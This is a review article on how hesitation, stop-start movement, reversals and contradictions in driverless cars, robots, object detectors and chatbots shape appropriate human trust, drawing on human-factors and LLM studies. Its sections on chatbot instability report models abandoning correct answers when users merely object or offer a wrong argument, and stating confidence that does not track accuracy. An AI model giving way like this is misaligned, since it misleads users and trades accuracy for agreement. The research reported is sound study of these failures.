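# How Hesitation and Reversals in AI Systems Affect Appropriate Human Trust

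## Trust, reliance and visible indecision

Automated systems sometimes show indecision, as when a car brakes and moves off again, a robot arm stops halfway to its target, or a chatbot takes back what it told a user a minute earlier. People who see this use it to judge, well or badly, how far they can depend on the system. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have examined that judgment for decades under the name of trust in automation. Researchers working on self-driving vehicles, robots and large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) have since begun to study it too. In practice, it matters whether hesitation leads people to rely on a system more sensibly or only makes them rely on it less.

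*Driving Style* (Oliveira, Proctor and colleagues, 2019) reports on rides that 43 people took in small driverless pods inside an English warehouse laid out like a town center. For 22 of the riders, the pods slowed and crept out at every T-junction, as a driver does at a blind corner, even when the way was clear. They stopped only if another pod was coming. One passenger thought this was reasonable, since the cameras would have to get past the corner before they could detect anything. Another expected a pod with all-round sensors to detect immediately whether the way was safe, and saw no reason for it to edge out. The researchers had scripted the routes in advance, so the creeping did not reflect any doubt in the software.

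In a less staged study, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT's help. One question was whether Tesla showed its first car before or after Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT gave one participant 2008 as the car's date, and later 2006. Dropbox was founded in 2007, so the two dates lead to opposite answers. The participant noticed the change, spent three more rounds checking individual facts, and got the question right.

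### Trust and reliance

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude: a person's expectation that a human or machine agent will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is what the person then does, such as accepting the system's output or leaving it in control. *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Rezaei Khavas, Ahmadzadeh and Robinette, 2020) found that many studies of robots had adopted the same definition of trust.

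Trust and reliance can differ because several steps lie between them. Lee and See borrow a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behavior if circumstances allow. An operator can trust an automatic controller and still not use it, because switching it on takes too long. Self-confidence also affects reliance. People who doubt their own skill rely on automation more, while people who are sure of themselves take manual control sooner when their trust is low. So if a driver grabs the wheel after a car hesitates, lower trust is only one possible reason.

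Trust is appropriate, or calibrated, when it matches what the system can do. Too much trust can lead to overreliance. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Too little trust can lead to underreliance, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

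Besides a correct overall level of trust, Lee and See ask for resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce large differences in trust, and for specificity, meaning that people trust the right function at the right time. A person whose trust has high temporal specificity trusts the system more when it is capable and less when it is not. Visible indecision could help with this, since it might mark the difficult moments.

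Trust takes time to recover after a fault. In the time-series studies that Lee and See review, a fault had its largest effect on trust immediately, and the remaining effect then faded exponentially. A hesitation in one hard case could therefore lower trust in the next few easy cases.

Lee and See's (2004) first recommendation to designers is to "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust." Their reason is that a person who relies on automation at the right times can perform better with it than either would alone.

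### Ratings, agreement and takeovers

Researchers mostly measure an attitude by asking people about it. The questionnaire that Jian and colleagues published in 2000 is the most cited in automation experiments, according to *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024). Oliveira and colleagues gave it to their passengers after each of four rides. It has 12 statements, such as "The autonomous pod is reliable", which people rate from 1 to 7. Seven statements measure trust and five measure distrust. The researchers reverse the distrust scores and add all 12 scores together, for a total between 12 and 84.

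Average trust scores rose from 59.3 after the first ride to 67.2 after the fourth among passengers in the creeping pods, and from 63.2 to 69.4 among passengers whose pods drove through clear junctions without slowing. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that creeping made no difference to trust, because with about 20 people per group, the study had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a difference of the size observed.

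A trust rating given at the end of a ride also cannot show which junction affected it. *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics* addresses this by letting people enter a rating whenever they like. If a robot moves erratically and then completes its task, people can rate it right after the erratic movement, before its success influences their rating. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of how researchers measure trust, warns that many write their own questionnaire items without testing whether the items measure trust.

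Reliance is easier to observe than trust. For systems that give advice, a common measure is agreement, or whether the person's final answer matches the system's. Agreement becomes informative when researchers count right and wrong advice separately. In the ChatGPT sessions that Kim and colleagues ran, the chatbot's first answer was correct in 34 tasks, and participants ended up with that answer in 33 of them. The first answer was wrong in 13 tasks, and participants ended up with it in 9. The overall agreement rate, 42 of 47, doesn't show that participants accepted most of the wrong answers. Agreement can also overstate reliance, because a person who already knows the answer will agree without relying on the system. For a larger experiment, Kim and colleagues therefore chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right.

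In driving studies, the corresponding behavior is a takeover, when the driver takes control back from the automation. In some experiments, people must choose at set intervals whether to rely on the system, while in others they can step in at any moment.

Drivers' trust ratings often don't match their behavior. *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019) compared conditions that gave drivers more or less awareness of their surroundings. Trusting behavior clearly differed between the conditions, although self-reported trust did not. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), drivers' ratings varied with the system's accuracy, while their behavior varied only with their initial trust. Timing may explain part of that mismatch, since the researchers recorded behavior during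 each scenario and collected ratings afterwards. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) recommends measuring the two separately, using scales for the attitude and observation for the behavior. A finding that hesitation "reduced trust" can therefore mean a lower questionnaire score, less agreement or more takeovers, and any of these can occur without the others.

### Four forms of indecision

Visible indecision is any pause, stop-start movement, reversal or contradiction that a person can observe, whatever the cause. The cause may be a noisy sensor, a badly placed threshold or chance. Observers can infer different things from each form of indecision.

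**Delay** is a pause before an action or an answer. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals in a day. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation check first. A spike in requests created a backlog, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Someone stuck behind one of these cars can't tell whether it has stopped because the junction is dangerous or because it is in a long queue for confirmation.

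**Stop-start movement** is an action that begins, slows or breaks off, and then resumes. Examples include the creeping pods and the robot arm that halts halfway. Passengers physically feel these changes, and people nearby have to guess what the machine will do next.

A **reversal** replaces one answer or action with an incompatible one on the same question. Tesla's move from 2008 to 2006 is an example. Unlike a delay, a reversal between factual answers proves that at least one of them is wrong, though it doesn't show which one.

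In a **contradiction**, the system makes two incompatible claims and withdraws neither. This can happen within one output. In the same study, for example, ChatGPT told a participant both that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more times than Tokyo and that each had hosted twice. It can also happen between outputs, as when two people ask a chatbot the same question and get incompatible replies. A user who sees only one of those replies has no way to notice the contradiction.

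A stated hedge differs from visible hesitation. A system can say "I am about 60% sure" while behaving steadily, and a car can waver at a junction while its display shows nothing unusual. Stated uncertainty and behavior need not change together. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, found that the confidence one small model stated in words fell as a conversation went on, even when its accuracy was flat or rising.

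### When hesitation carries information

Hesitation is diagnostic of error if the system hesitates more often when it is about to be wrong than when it is about to be right.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 800 right. It hesitates on 300 of them and gets 180 of those right. It makes the other 700 steadily and gets 620 right. The person working with it is right 75% of the time, whether or not the system hesitates. If the person always relies on the system, the pair gets 800 decisions right. If the person never relies on it, they get 750 right. If the person relies on it only when it is steady and decides the other 300 cases alone, they get 845 right, 620 from the system and 225 from the person.

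If hesitation were instead unrelated to error, the system would still get 800 right and hesitate on 300, but 240 of those 300 would be right, the same 80% as everywhere else. The selective policy would then yield 560 plus 225, or 785 correct answers, which is worse than the 800 from ignoring the hesitation.

| Policy | Correct, if hesitation tracks error | Correct, if hesitation is unrelated to error |
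|---|---|---|
| Always rely | 800 | 800 |
| Never rely | 750 | 750 |
| Rely only when the system is steady | 845 | 785 |

The person behaves the same way in both columns, reducing reliance from 1,000 cases to 700. In the first column, the system would have got 120 of the 300 cases the person takes over wrong. The person corrects 90 of these but gets wrong 45 of the 180 the system had right, for a net gain of 45 correct decisions. In the second column, the system would have got only 60 of the 300 wrong. The person corrects 45 of these but gets wrong 60 that the system had right, for a net loss of 15.

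The gain over always relying on the system equals the number of hesitant cases multiplied by the difference between the person's accuracy and the system's accuracy on those cases. A person who is right 75% of the time breaks even if the system is right in 225 of its 300 hesitant cases. If the system were right in 230 of them, hesitation would still be diagnostic, since 77% is below the system's overall accuracy of 80%, but the person would do better to disregard the hesitation.

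The person may also not be equally good at everything, because cases that are hard for a machine may be hard for people too. If, in the diagnostic version, the person is still right in 75% of cases overall but in only 55% of those where the system hesitates, the selective policy scores 620 plus 165, which is 785 again. Hesitation is then a good reason to get help from someone or something else, but not for this person to decide alone.

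A drop in trust after a system hesitates is a benefit if it occurs in cases where the person, or whoever they turn to, would do better than the system. A study that reports only the drop does not show whether it helped or harmed.

There is reason to doubt that a chatbot's reversal under pressure carries much information. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) told an older model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to "Think again" nine times without giving it any new facts. Its accuracy on math problems fell from 40.7% to 30.1% at the lowest point. When they repeated the question instead, on a smaller set of problems, accuracy moved by less than three percentage points, so the "Think again" prompt had produced most of the change.

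In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) took questions that seven models had answered correctly and showed each model an argument for a wrong option. The models switched away from between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers, with the highest rate coming from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. Even if that model also reversed every wrong answer, a reversal would be only 1.03 times as likely after an error as after a correct answer, so it would give almost no information about whether the first answer was wrong. For the most stable model, the same calculation gives a maximum of 5.7, so its reversals could be quite informative, but the experiment did not test this because it included no wrong first answers.

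A steady answer can also mislead users. In tests of mostly small open models, Tran found that replying only "I think that's wrong" led models to change correct answers but rarely to fix wrong ones. After one repeated request, 81 of the model Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers were still wrong, and asking again up to the fifth turn corrected two of them.

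## Why automated systems waver

An automated system can waver because of random noise, because it keeps recalculating its plan, because it is in a stand-off with someone else, or because it has new information. The wavering can look the same from outside whatever the cause, but some causes are much more likely than others to indicate an error.

### A noisy estimate near a threshold

Suppose a car brakes when its estimate of collision risk is above 0.50 and releases the brakes when the estimate is below 0.50. The true risk stays at 0.48, so the car should not brake. But each estimate includes a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the car makes ten independent estimates a second.

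The threshold is 0.02 (0.4 standard deviations) above the true risk, so an error pushes the estimate over it 34.5% of the time. The car switches whenever consecutive estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The probability of that is 2 × 0.345 × 0.655, or 0.45, so at ten updates a second the car switches about 4.5 times a second, even though nothing on the road has changed.

| True risk | Updates on which the car wrongly brakes | Switches per second |
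|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 34.5% | 4.5 |
| 0.45 | 15.9% | 2.7 |
| 0.40 | 2.3% | 0.4 |
| 0.35 | 0.1% | 0.03 |

Errors in consecutive camera frames tend to resemble each other, so the system switches less often. If the true risk were exactly 0.50, independent errors would produce five switches a second, while errors with a correlation of 0.9 between consecutive updates would produce about 1.4. Designers can reduce switching further with hysteresis, which uses one threshold to start braking and a lower one to stop.

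Switching is a sign of error here, since the car is wrong more often in the rows where it switches more. These errors matter little if the threshold is in the right place, though, because at a risk of 0.48 braking and not braking are almost equally good. A serious error can persist with little switching. If a dirty sensor leads the car to estimate a risk of about 0.30 when the true risk is 0.80, with the same random error added, the car is wrong on practically every update but switches only about once every 26 minutes.

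### Objects that flicker

Object detectors also give each possible object a confidence score and report only those that score above a threshold. *Albireo* (2026), a paper on video detection for low-power devices, describes how a visible object's score can drop below the threshold for one frame because of motion blur, a change in lighting or something passing in front of the object.

Tracking software can lengthen the gap left by a missed detection. Some trackers delete an object after a single miss and then require several new detections before reporting it again. If a tracker requires three, one missed frame removes the object from its output for three frames.

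The box that a detector draws around an object can also shake. *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (Wang, Meng et al., 2024) attributes this to sensor noise, slight changes in the scene and models that are too sensitive to both. A self-driving car estimates an object's speed from changes in its position. If the center of the box jumps 20 cm between frames a tenth of a second apart, the object seems to be moving at 2 meters per second until a filter corrects the estimate. In one of the paper's examples, a shaking box made a stationary vehicle look as if it were about to merge into traffic. The label that a detector gives an object can also change repeatedly, as it did in an Uber test car before the car killed a pedestrian in 2018.

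A detector that flickers may still be accurate. Wang and colleagues scored detectors on how much their confidence in an object and their estimates of its position, size and heading varied between frames, and found no evident correlation between these scores and standard accuracy scores. *On The Stability of Video Detection and Tracking* (2016) had already reported a low correlation for detectors that work on ordinary video.

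Within a single detector, however, flicker is good evidence that the detector is making a mistake at that moment. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) describes an automatic alarm for flicker in video of vehicles. The researchers checked 50 randomly chosen alarms by hand and found that the detector's output was wrong in 96% of them. Vehicles don't vanish for a fraction of a second, so the detector must have been wrong in at least one of the frames. The alarm cannot catch a steady error, such as a pedestrian the detector misses in every frame.

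### Plans that change many times a second

Many robots plan several seconds ahead, carry out only the first part of the plan, and then plan again with fresh sensor data. Engineers call this receding-horizon control. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, describes it as a form of feedback because each new plan reflects what has happened since the last one. Unless designers tie each new plan to the last one, the two can differ sharply.

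*Don't Shake the Wheel* (Song, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies wavering in self-driving software that generates several candidate paths, scores them and follows the best. The system typically had 18 candidates, six each for turning left, turning right and going straight. Suppose passing a parked van scores 0.51 and waiting behind it scores 0.49. A small change in the camera image can reverse the order, and a car that has begun to pull out will brake again. If this keeps happening, the car completes neither maneuver, even though either would have been fine.

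To steady the plans, Song and colleagues favored candidates close to the previous path and gave the planner information from earlier frames. They compared it with an existing planner on 17 recorded scenes with turns, with both planning six seconds ahead. By their measure, the gap between consecutive plans was about a third smaller, and the collision rate of the planned paths was 26% lower. This suggests that at least some of the unsteady plans were probably bad. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of steadiness, because information from earlier frames could have prevented collisions by itself, for instance by letting the planner keep track of a car that had passed out of view.

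A change of plan may mean that the system has lost track of something, or only that two good options were nearly tied.

### Robots and people who wait for each other

A robot with accurate sensors can still hesitate, because its best move depends on what someone else does. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a video study of robots in places such as airports, describes a cleaning robot that halted in front of a group of passengers. They couldn't tell whether it was letting them go first. When they started to walk around it, the robot began to move too, and a mother and child had to hurry to get past.

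*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) distinguishes several ways in which machines can block one another. In a deadlock, each waits for something that another holds, such as the next stretch of aisle, and none can move. In a livelock, each backs away to let the other pass, so both keep moving without getting anywhere. In an oscillation, fixing one deadlock creates another, and fixing that one brings back the first.

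Deadlock can also happen with pedestrians. *From Imitation to Alignment* (2026) reports that its sidewalk robot sometimes stopped at a crosswalk and stayed there as long as a pedestrian remained nearby. If the pedestrian is also waiting for the robot to go first, neither will move until somebody intervenes.

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes a related failure called the "freezing robot" problem. A robot in a crowd predicts where each person will walk and searches for a path that avoids them all. Its predictions become less certain the further ahead it predicts. For example, an uncertainty of 0.3 meters per second in a person's velocity becomes an uncertainty in their position of 0.3 meters after one second and 1.5 meters after five. In a dense crowd, the areas where people might be soon cover the whole floor. The planner then classifies every path as unsafe, and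 the robot stops or makes an unnecessary detour.

Trautman showed that the robot can freeze even if it predicts exactly where each person would walk. If people approach shoulder to shoulder and the robot assumes that they will keep to their paths whatever it does, it will find no gap. But people make room for each other, and they would often make room for the robot, so it needs a model of that cooperation as well as better predictions.

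Trautman and Krause predicted everyone's path jointly, treating the robot as another member of the crowd. Their method takes separate predictions for each person and multiplies them by a factor that is small whenever two paths come too close at the same moment. This makes combinations in which everyone shifts a little the most probable, and the robot follows its own path in the most probable combination.

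In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested robot navigation in 488 runs across a six-meter stretch of a university cafeteria at lunchtime. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than twice as often as the basic cooperative planner, and more than three times as often as a cooperative version that also allowed for people heading to different food counters. That version performed about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. An operator stayed within a few meters of the robot on every run, which probably affected how the crowd moved.

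A frozen robot has usually made an error, since a path typically exists, and a person who takes over is likely to do better. But the freeze is not evidence of poor sensors or poor judgment elsewhere, so it is a mistake to conclude from it that the robot can't cope with an empty corridor. A stand-off at a doorway is even weaker evidence of a fault, because two people with perfect eyesight often get into one.

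### Forecasts that change with new data

Sometimes a system changes course because it receives new information. Suppose a car estimates a 50% chance that a pedestrian will cross. The pedestrian then steps toward the curb. People who are about to cross are four times as likely to do this as people who aren't, so the estimate rises to 80%. Then the pedestrian stops to check a phone. If people who aren't about to cross are four times as likely to do that as people who are, the estimate falls back to 50%. The car may brake and then release the brakes, and both decisions can be right.

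A good forecast should move only a limited amount. If it fully uses the available data, nobody can predict from those data whether it will next rise or fall. The sum of its squared changes until the outcome is known therefore averages p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability. For a forecast that starts at 50%, that average is 0.25.

The noisy car soon exceeds this limit. Its true risk never changes, but the squared difference between one estimate and the next averages 2 × 0.05², or 0.005. At ten updates a second, the total passes 0.25 after five seconds. A single forecast can exceed the limit by chance, but a system that exceeds it on average over many events must be passing noise on to its users or using its data poorly in some other way.

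When new data cause a forecast to reverse, the new forecast is on average more accurate than the old one, so the reversal by itself is a reason to distrust only the old one.

### Random sampling in language models

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word or word fragment and then, in most chatbots, picking one at random according to those probabilities. If it gives "true" a probability of 60% and "false" 40%, two people who ask the same question will get different answers 48% of the time. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Halving the temperature in this example would raise "true" to 69%. At a temperature of zero, the model would always answer "true" and so look certain, although its underlying probabilities would still be 60 to 40.

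In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT whether each of 719 hypotheses from business journals was true or false, asking each question ten times. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the published finding. GPT-3.5 was right 76.5% of the time in 2024, and GPT-5 mini, a small model, was right 80% of the time in 2025.

The 2025 model gave the same answer all ten times for 86.8% of the hypotheses. It was right every time for about 73% of them and wrong every time for another 13.9%. SciTechDaily mistakenly reported the 73% figure as the share of cases with consistent answers.

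When the model never changed its answer, it was right about 84% of the time (72.9 out of 86.8). Since overall accuracy was 80%, it must have been right only about half the time on the remaining 13.2%. Inconsistency was therefore a strong warning sign, but only a user who repeats the question would see it.

Most of the errors came without that warning, since about 70% of the wrong answers were on hypotheses that the model got wrong every time. It strongly tended to answer "true", and was right on only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the research had not supported. Like the car with the dirty sensor, it was biased, and repeating the question doesn't reveal a bias.

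### Models that give way when challenged

Chatbots also change their answers when a user objects. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) measured this in the FlipFlop experiment. A model answered a question, received a challenge such as "Are you sure?", and then kept or changed its answer. Across 67,640 conversations with ten models of the time, the models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points.

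The wording of the challenge made a large difference. Models changed 23.5% of their answers after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and 57.3% after "I don't think so, are you sure?" Neither question contains information about the right answer.

Laban and colleagues challenged both wrong and right answers, which is necessary to tell whether a reversal is evidence that the first answer was wrong. All ten models changed wrong answers more often than right ones. For nine of them, wrong answers were only 1.1 to 1.5 times as likely to change. The tenth, GPT-4, changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones.

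Even GPT-4's reversals usually made its answers worse. Its first answers were right 88% of the time, so most of the answers it could reverse were right. By calculation, about 72% of its reversals replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The chance that a first answer was wrong was 12% overall and about 28% when GPT-4 reversed it, so a reversal is a reason to check the answer but not to accept the new one.

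Laban and colleagues suggested that models may give way to empty challenges because users in the training data mostly object when the model is wrong, so models learn to back down whenever someone objects. They retrained one small model on conversations in which backing down was correct half the time, and its loss of accuracy when challenged shrank from 9.5 points to 3.8. The result fits their explanation but does not rule out others, such as human raters rewarding agreeable answers during training.

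More recent models vary widely in how readily they change their answers when given an argument for a wrong option. *Who Flips?*, which Nikeghbal and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, showed this using 2,052 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They set the temperature to zero, so random sampling is an unlikely cause of the changes. In a second version, they told each model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session.

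| Model | Correct answers abandoned, argument unattributed | Correct answers abandoned, argument attributed to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% |

The rates depended much more on which model was challenged than on which model wrote the argument. They also varied by subject, from 20.9% in elementary mathematics to 80.8% in moral disputes. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning modes, and the table includes none of the flagship models of late 2026, which may change their answers less often.

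Nikeghbal and colleagues did not test wrong first answers, but they found that models were more likely to abandon answers they had initially hedged. If hedged answers are also wrong more often, a reversal would be some evidence that the first answer was wrong.

Models can change position even when the user doesn't object. Ratnakar and Raghavendra (2025), in *The Chameleon Nature of LLMs*, held 1,180 conversations with models on contentious topics such as gene editing, each with 15 probing questions. The models could draw on web searches, and another model labeled each reply as supportive, critical, balanced or unclear. Gemini-2.5-Flash changed position about 1.9 times per conversation, Llama-4-Maverick about 5.4 times and GPT-4o-mini about 9.2 times. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 made almost no difference, so random sampling was not the main cause.

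These counts probably overstate the instability. About a third of the questions asked for things like counterevidence or criticism of a study's methods, and the labeling instructions defined "supportive" as agreeing with the premise of the question. A model with a stable view could therefore be labeled as changing its position just because it was asked to argue for gene editing in one question and against it in another. Because the topics have no agreed answers, the counts also can't show whether a model that shifts more is wrong more often.

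## Automation whose reliability varies

People who supervise a machine often can't tell why it wavers, so they have to judge it mostly by how often it has been right. In laboratory experiments, researchers can control how evenly a machine's errors occur. Two of the best-known results seem to conflict. People running a simulated dairy trusted a pump least when its errors were random, but people in a simulated cockpit caught more of the automation's failures when its reliability kept changing than when it stayed the same.

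### A pump with constant or random errors

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, asked operators to run a simulated milk pasteurization plant. Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, later rebuilt the simulation. Milk flows from a vat through a heater, and counts as pasteurized if it comes out between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius. Cooler milk returns to the vat, and hotter milk burns and goes to waste. The operators' job is to pasteurize as much milk as possible. They control the heating by hand, and can either type in the pump's rate or leave it to an automatic controller.

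In Lee's version, the pump ran at exactly the requested rate, at a constant 10% above it, or at a rate that varied randomly around it, with a standard deviation of 2%. The display of the pump's rate could also be accurate, 10% too high, or randomly wrong. Every operator worked with all nine combinations.

The original operators, six male engineering students, trusted the exact pump most and the randomly erring pump least. The displays affected their trust in the same order. Their trust grew as they gained experience with the exact pump and with the constant error, but not with the random error. One likely reason is that people can learn to adjust their requests to correct a constant error, but not a random one. For example, to get 20 liters a second from a pump that always delivers 10% too much, an operator can ask for 18.2.

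The random error was much smaller, though. Its standard deviation was 2%, so it averaged 1.6% in size, about a sixth of the constant error. If the original errors were about these sizes, the operators trusted a pump with small, unpredictable errors less than one with a large, constant error. Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even if it didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Wavering could therefore lower trust in a system even when it does no harm.

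Lee repeated the experiment with 12 male students and dropped three whose plants had crashed. Averaging the trust ratings across the nine combinations gives these scores out of 100:

| Type of error | Trust, by error in the pump | Trust, by error in the display |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3 | 83.0 |
| Constant | 76.3 | 79.0 |
| Random | 80.3 | 74.9 |

This time, the pump's errors had no significant effect on trust. Operators trusted the pump with random errors as much as the exact one. They also pasteurized about 95% of the milk with it, compared with about 91% when the pump had a constant error, so their trust may simply have depended on how well they did.

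The random display did lower trust significantly, by about eight points compared with the accurate display. This display is the closest the dairy experiments come to visible indecision, because its reading fluctuated for reasons unrelated to how well the pump was working. Operators were rating their trust in the pump, so they seem to have blamed it for a fault in its gauge. In interviews, nine of the 12 students said they had noticed errors, but they couldn't tell how the pump's errors differed from the display's. This comparison used only nine people's ratings, but Lee found the same effect of the display, and again none of the pump, in a second replication with male and female engineering students.

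FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one failed replication of the original study, published by Lee and colleagues in 2021. That failure doesn't settle whether random errors lower trust, because the replication mainly tested whether people's early trust rests on faith in a machine or on its observed behavior. The operators also used the automation differently in the two studies. The original six left the pump on automatic about 12% of the time, compared with about 64% for Lee's first group.

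### Missed failures under steady reliability

Muir and Moray also found that the more operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it, so a loss of trust might make people more watchful. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) tested whether varying reliability protects against complacency, meaning failing to check a machine because one assumes without good reason that it is working.

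In a simple flight simulation, 24 adults kept a moving target centered with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks, and watched four gauges for malfunctions that a computer might miss, all at the same time. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. When the computer detected one, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When the computer missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the problem and press a key.

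The computer caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for some participants and nine in every block for others. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and nine from block to block. Taken together, the participants with constant reliability therefore had the same average number of malfunctions to catch themselves as those with alternating reliability, 4.5 per block.

The two conditions did not differ significantly in the first block, but in all 11 later blocks, people whose computer alternated in reliability detected significantly more of its failures. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate under constant reliability stayed low. Out of 4.5 malfunctions, someone who catches 80% leaves about one uncorrected, while someone who catches 40% would leave nearly three. Performance on the joystick and fuel tasks was about the same in both conditions, so the better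 monitoring did not make it worse.

People whose computer missed seven malfunctions in every block monitored no better than people whose computer missed two. Consistent reliability, rather than high reliability, seems to have made them complacent. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, people who had been used to consistent reliability improved, but they still did worse than people whose automation had varied in reliability.

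Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported that the gap became substantial after about 20 minutes. In another of their experiments, where watching the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very well whether or not reliability varied. Uneven reliability may therefore help a driver who is also reading messages more than a safety monitor who only watches.

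The dairy and cockpit results are compatible, partly because reliability varied differently in the two studies. The pump's random error affected every command, while the cockpit computer's failure rate changed once every ten minutes. Another reason is that dairy operators who doubted the pump could take it over, while cockpit participants couldn't switch the computer off and could only watch the gauges. In Lee's first replication, operators with less trust adjusted the pump by hand more often. Lower trust may also explain why alternating reliability improved monitoring in the cockpit study, but Parasuraman and colleagues reported detection rates, not trust ratings.

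The cockpit computer also never showed hesitation, and its green light stayed on during every failure just as it did when nothing was wrong. Participants could learn that the computer was unreliable, but they got no hint about when it was failing. Diagnostic hesitation would provide that hint. To test its value, researchers could keep the number of failures the same and make the light flicker mostly during failures for one group, at random for a second, and never for a third. If both flicker groups monitored better than the steady-light group, flicker would be keeping people alert even when it was unrelated to failures. If only the first group did, the benefit would come from the information about when the computer was failing.

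### False alarms and misses

A car braking for no reason is a kind of false alarm. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared false alarms with missed failures. They asked 32 students to keep a drifting target centered with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The students completed 80 trials of 30 seconds each, half of which included a failure.

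One group of students had no help. The other three had an aid that gave a spoken warning of failures. For one of these groups, the aid was perfect. For another, it announced all 40 failures but also gave false alarms in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. For the last group, it gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both flawed aids were right in 48 of 80 trials, or 60%. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

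| Aid | Sensitivity | Seconds to report a failure | Seconds to report a failure after a correct alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 | – |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Prone to misses | 2.61 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| Prone to false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 | 1.69 |

Sensitivity measures how well people told failures from normal readings, with zero meaning they were guessing. Students were less accurate and slower with the aid that gave false alarms than with no aid. The aid that missed failures did not make them significantly less accurate or significantly slower than having no aid.

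Much of the delay was reasonable. Only 40 of the 72 alarms (56%) from the aid prone to false alarms were correct, so it made sense to check the gauge before acting. Students told the alarms apart to some extent, accepting 93% of the correct ones and 35% of the false ones.

Their reaction to silence was harder to justify, because this aid never missed a failure and they had no need to watch the gauge while it was silent. Yet before any alarm sounded, they kept the target centered less accurately than students with the perfect aid, which suggests that they were watching the gauge anyway. They seem to have lost trust in the aid as a whole, not just in its alarms. Students whose aid missed failures distinguished better between its alarms and its silence. They responded to the alarms about as fast as students with the perfect aid, but they rarely accepted the silence when a failure had occurred.

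Eye-tracking data also support this. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tracked where pilots looked while they flew a simulated drone. Dixon and colleagues report that frequent false alarms drew the pilots' eyes toward the system gauges and away from their other tasks. The effects of false alarms and misses aren't always so distinct, since in other work misses also made people somewhat less willing to act on alarms.

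By analogy, drivers whose car often brakes for nothing may be slower to accept a necessary stop and may watch the road more closely when the car is driving steadily. The extra watching would help if the car also missed hazards, but in the experiment the students' extra watching was wasted effort. The comparison is limited because students heard a false alarm in 40% of trials, far more often than most drivers would tolerate, and because an alarm leaves the decision to the person, whereas a braking car has already acted.

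### How trust recovers after a failure

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reviews research finding that trust usually rises when automation succeeds and falls when it fails. Findings differ on whether trust fully recovers after a failure. Lee's review describes a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray in which trust rose again after a fault but did not return to its earlier level. In *The more you know*, Kraus (2019) studied drivers whose automated car occasionally asked them to take over. According to Lee, their trust dipped only right after a request and otherwise kept growing. A request to take over might damage trust less than a fault the person has to discover, because it shows that the car has detected a limit, but the two studies differed in too many ways to confirm this.

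In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction*, Liu, Akash and colleagues (2021) had people watch online recordings of an automated car driving through ten intersections and rate their trust after each one. The car began braking more than 60 meters before the stop line at "high reliability" intersections, but less than 25 meters before it at "low reliability" ones. At 50 km/h, stopping in 25 meters takes a deceleration of about 3.9 meters per second squared, compared with 1.6 over 60 meters, so the difference would have been easy to see.

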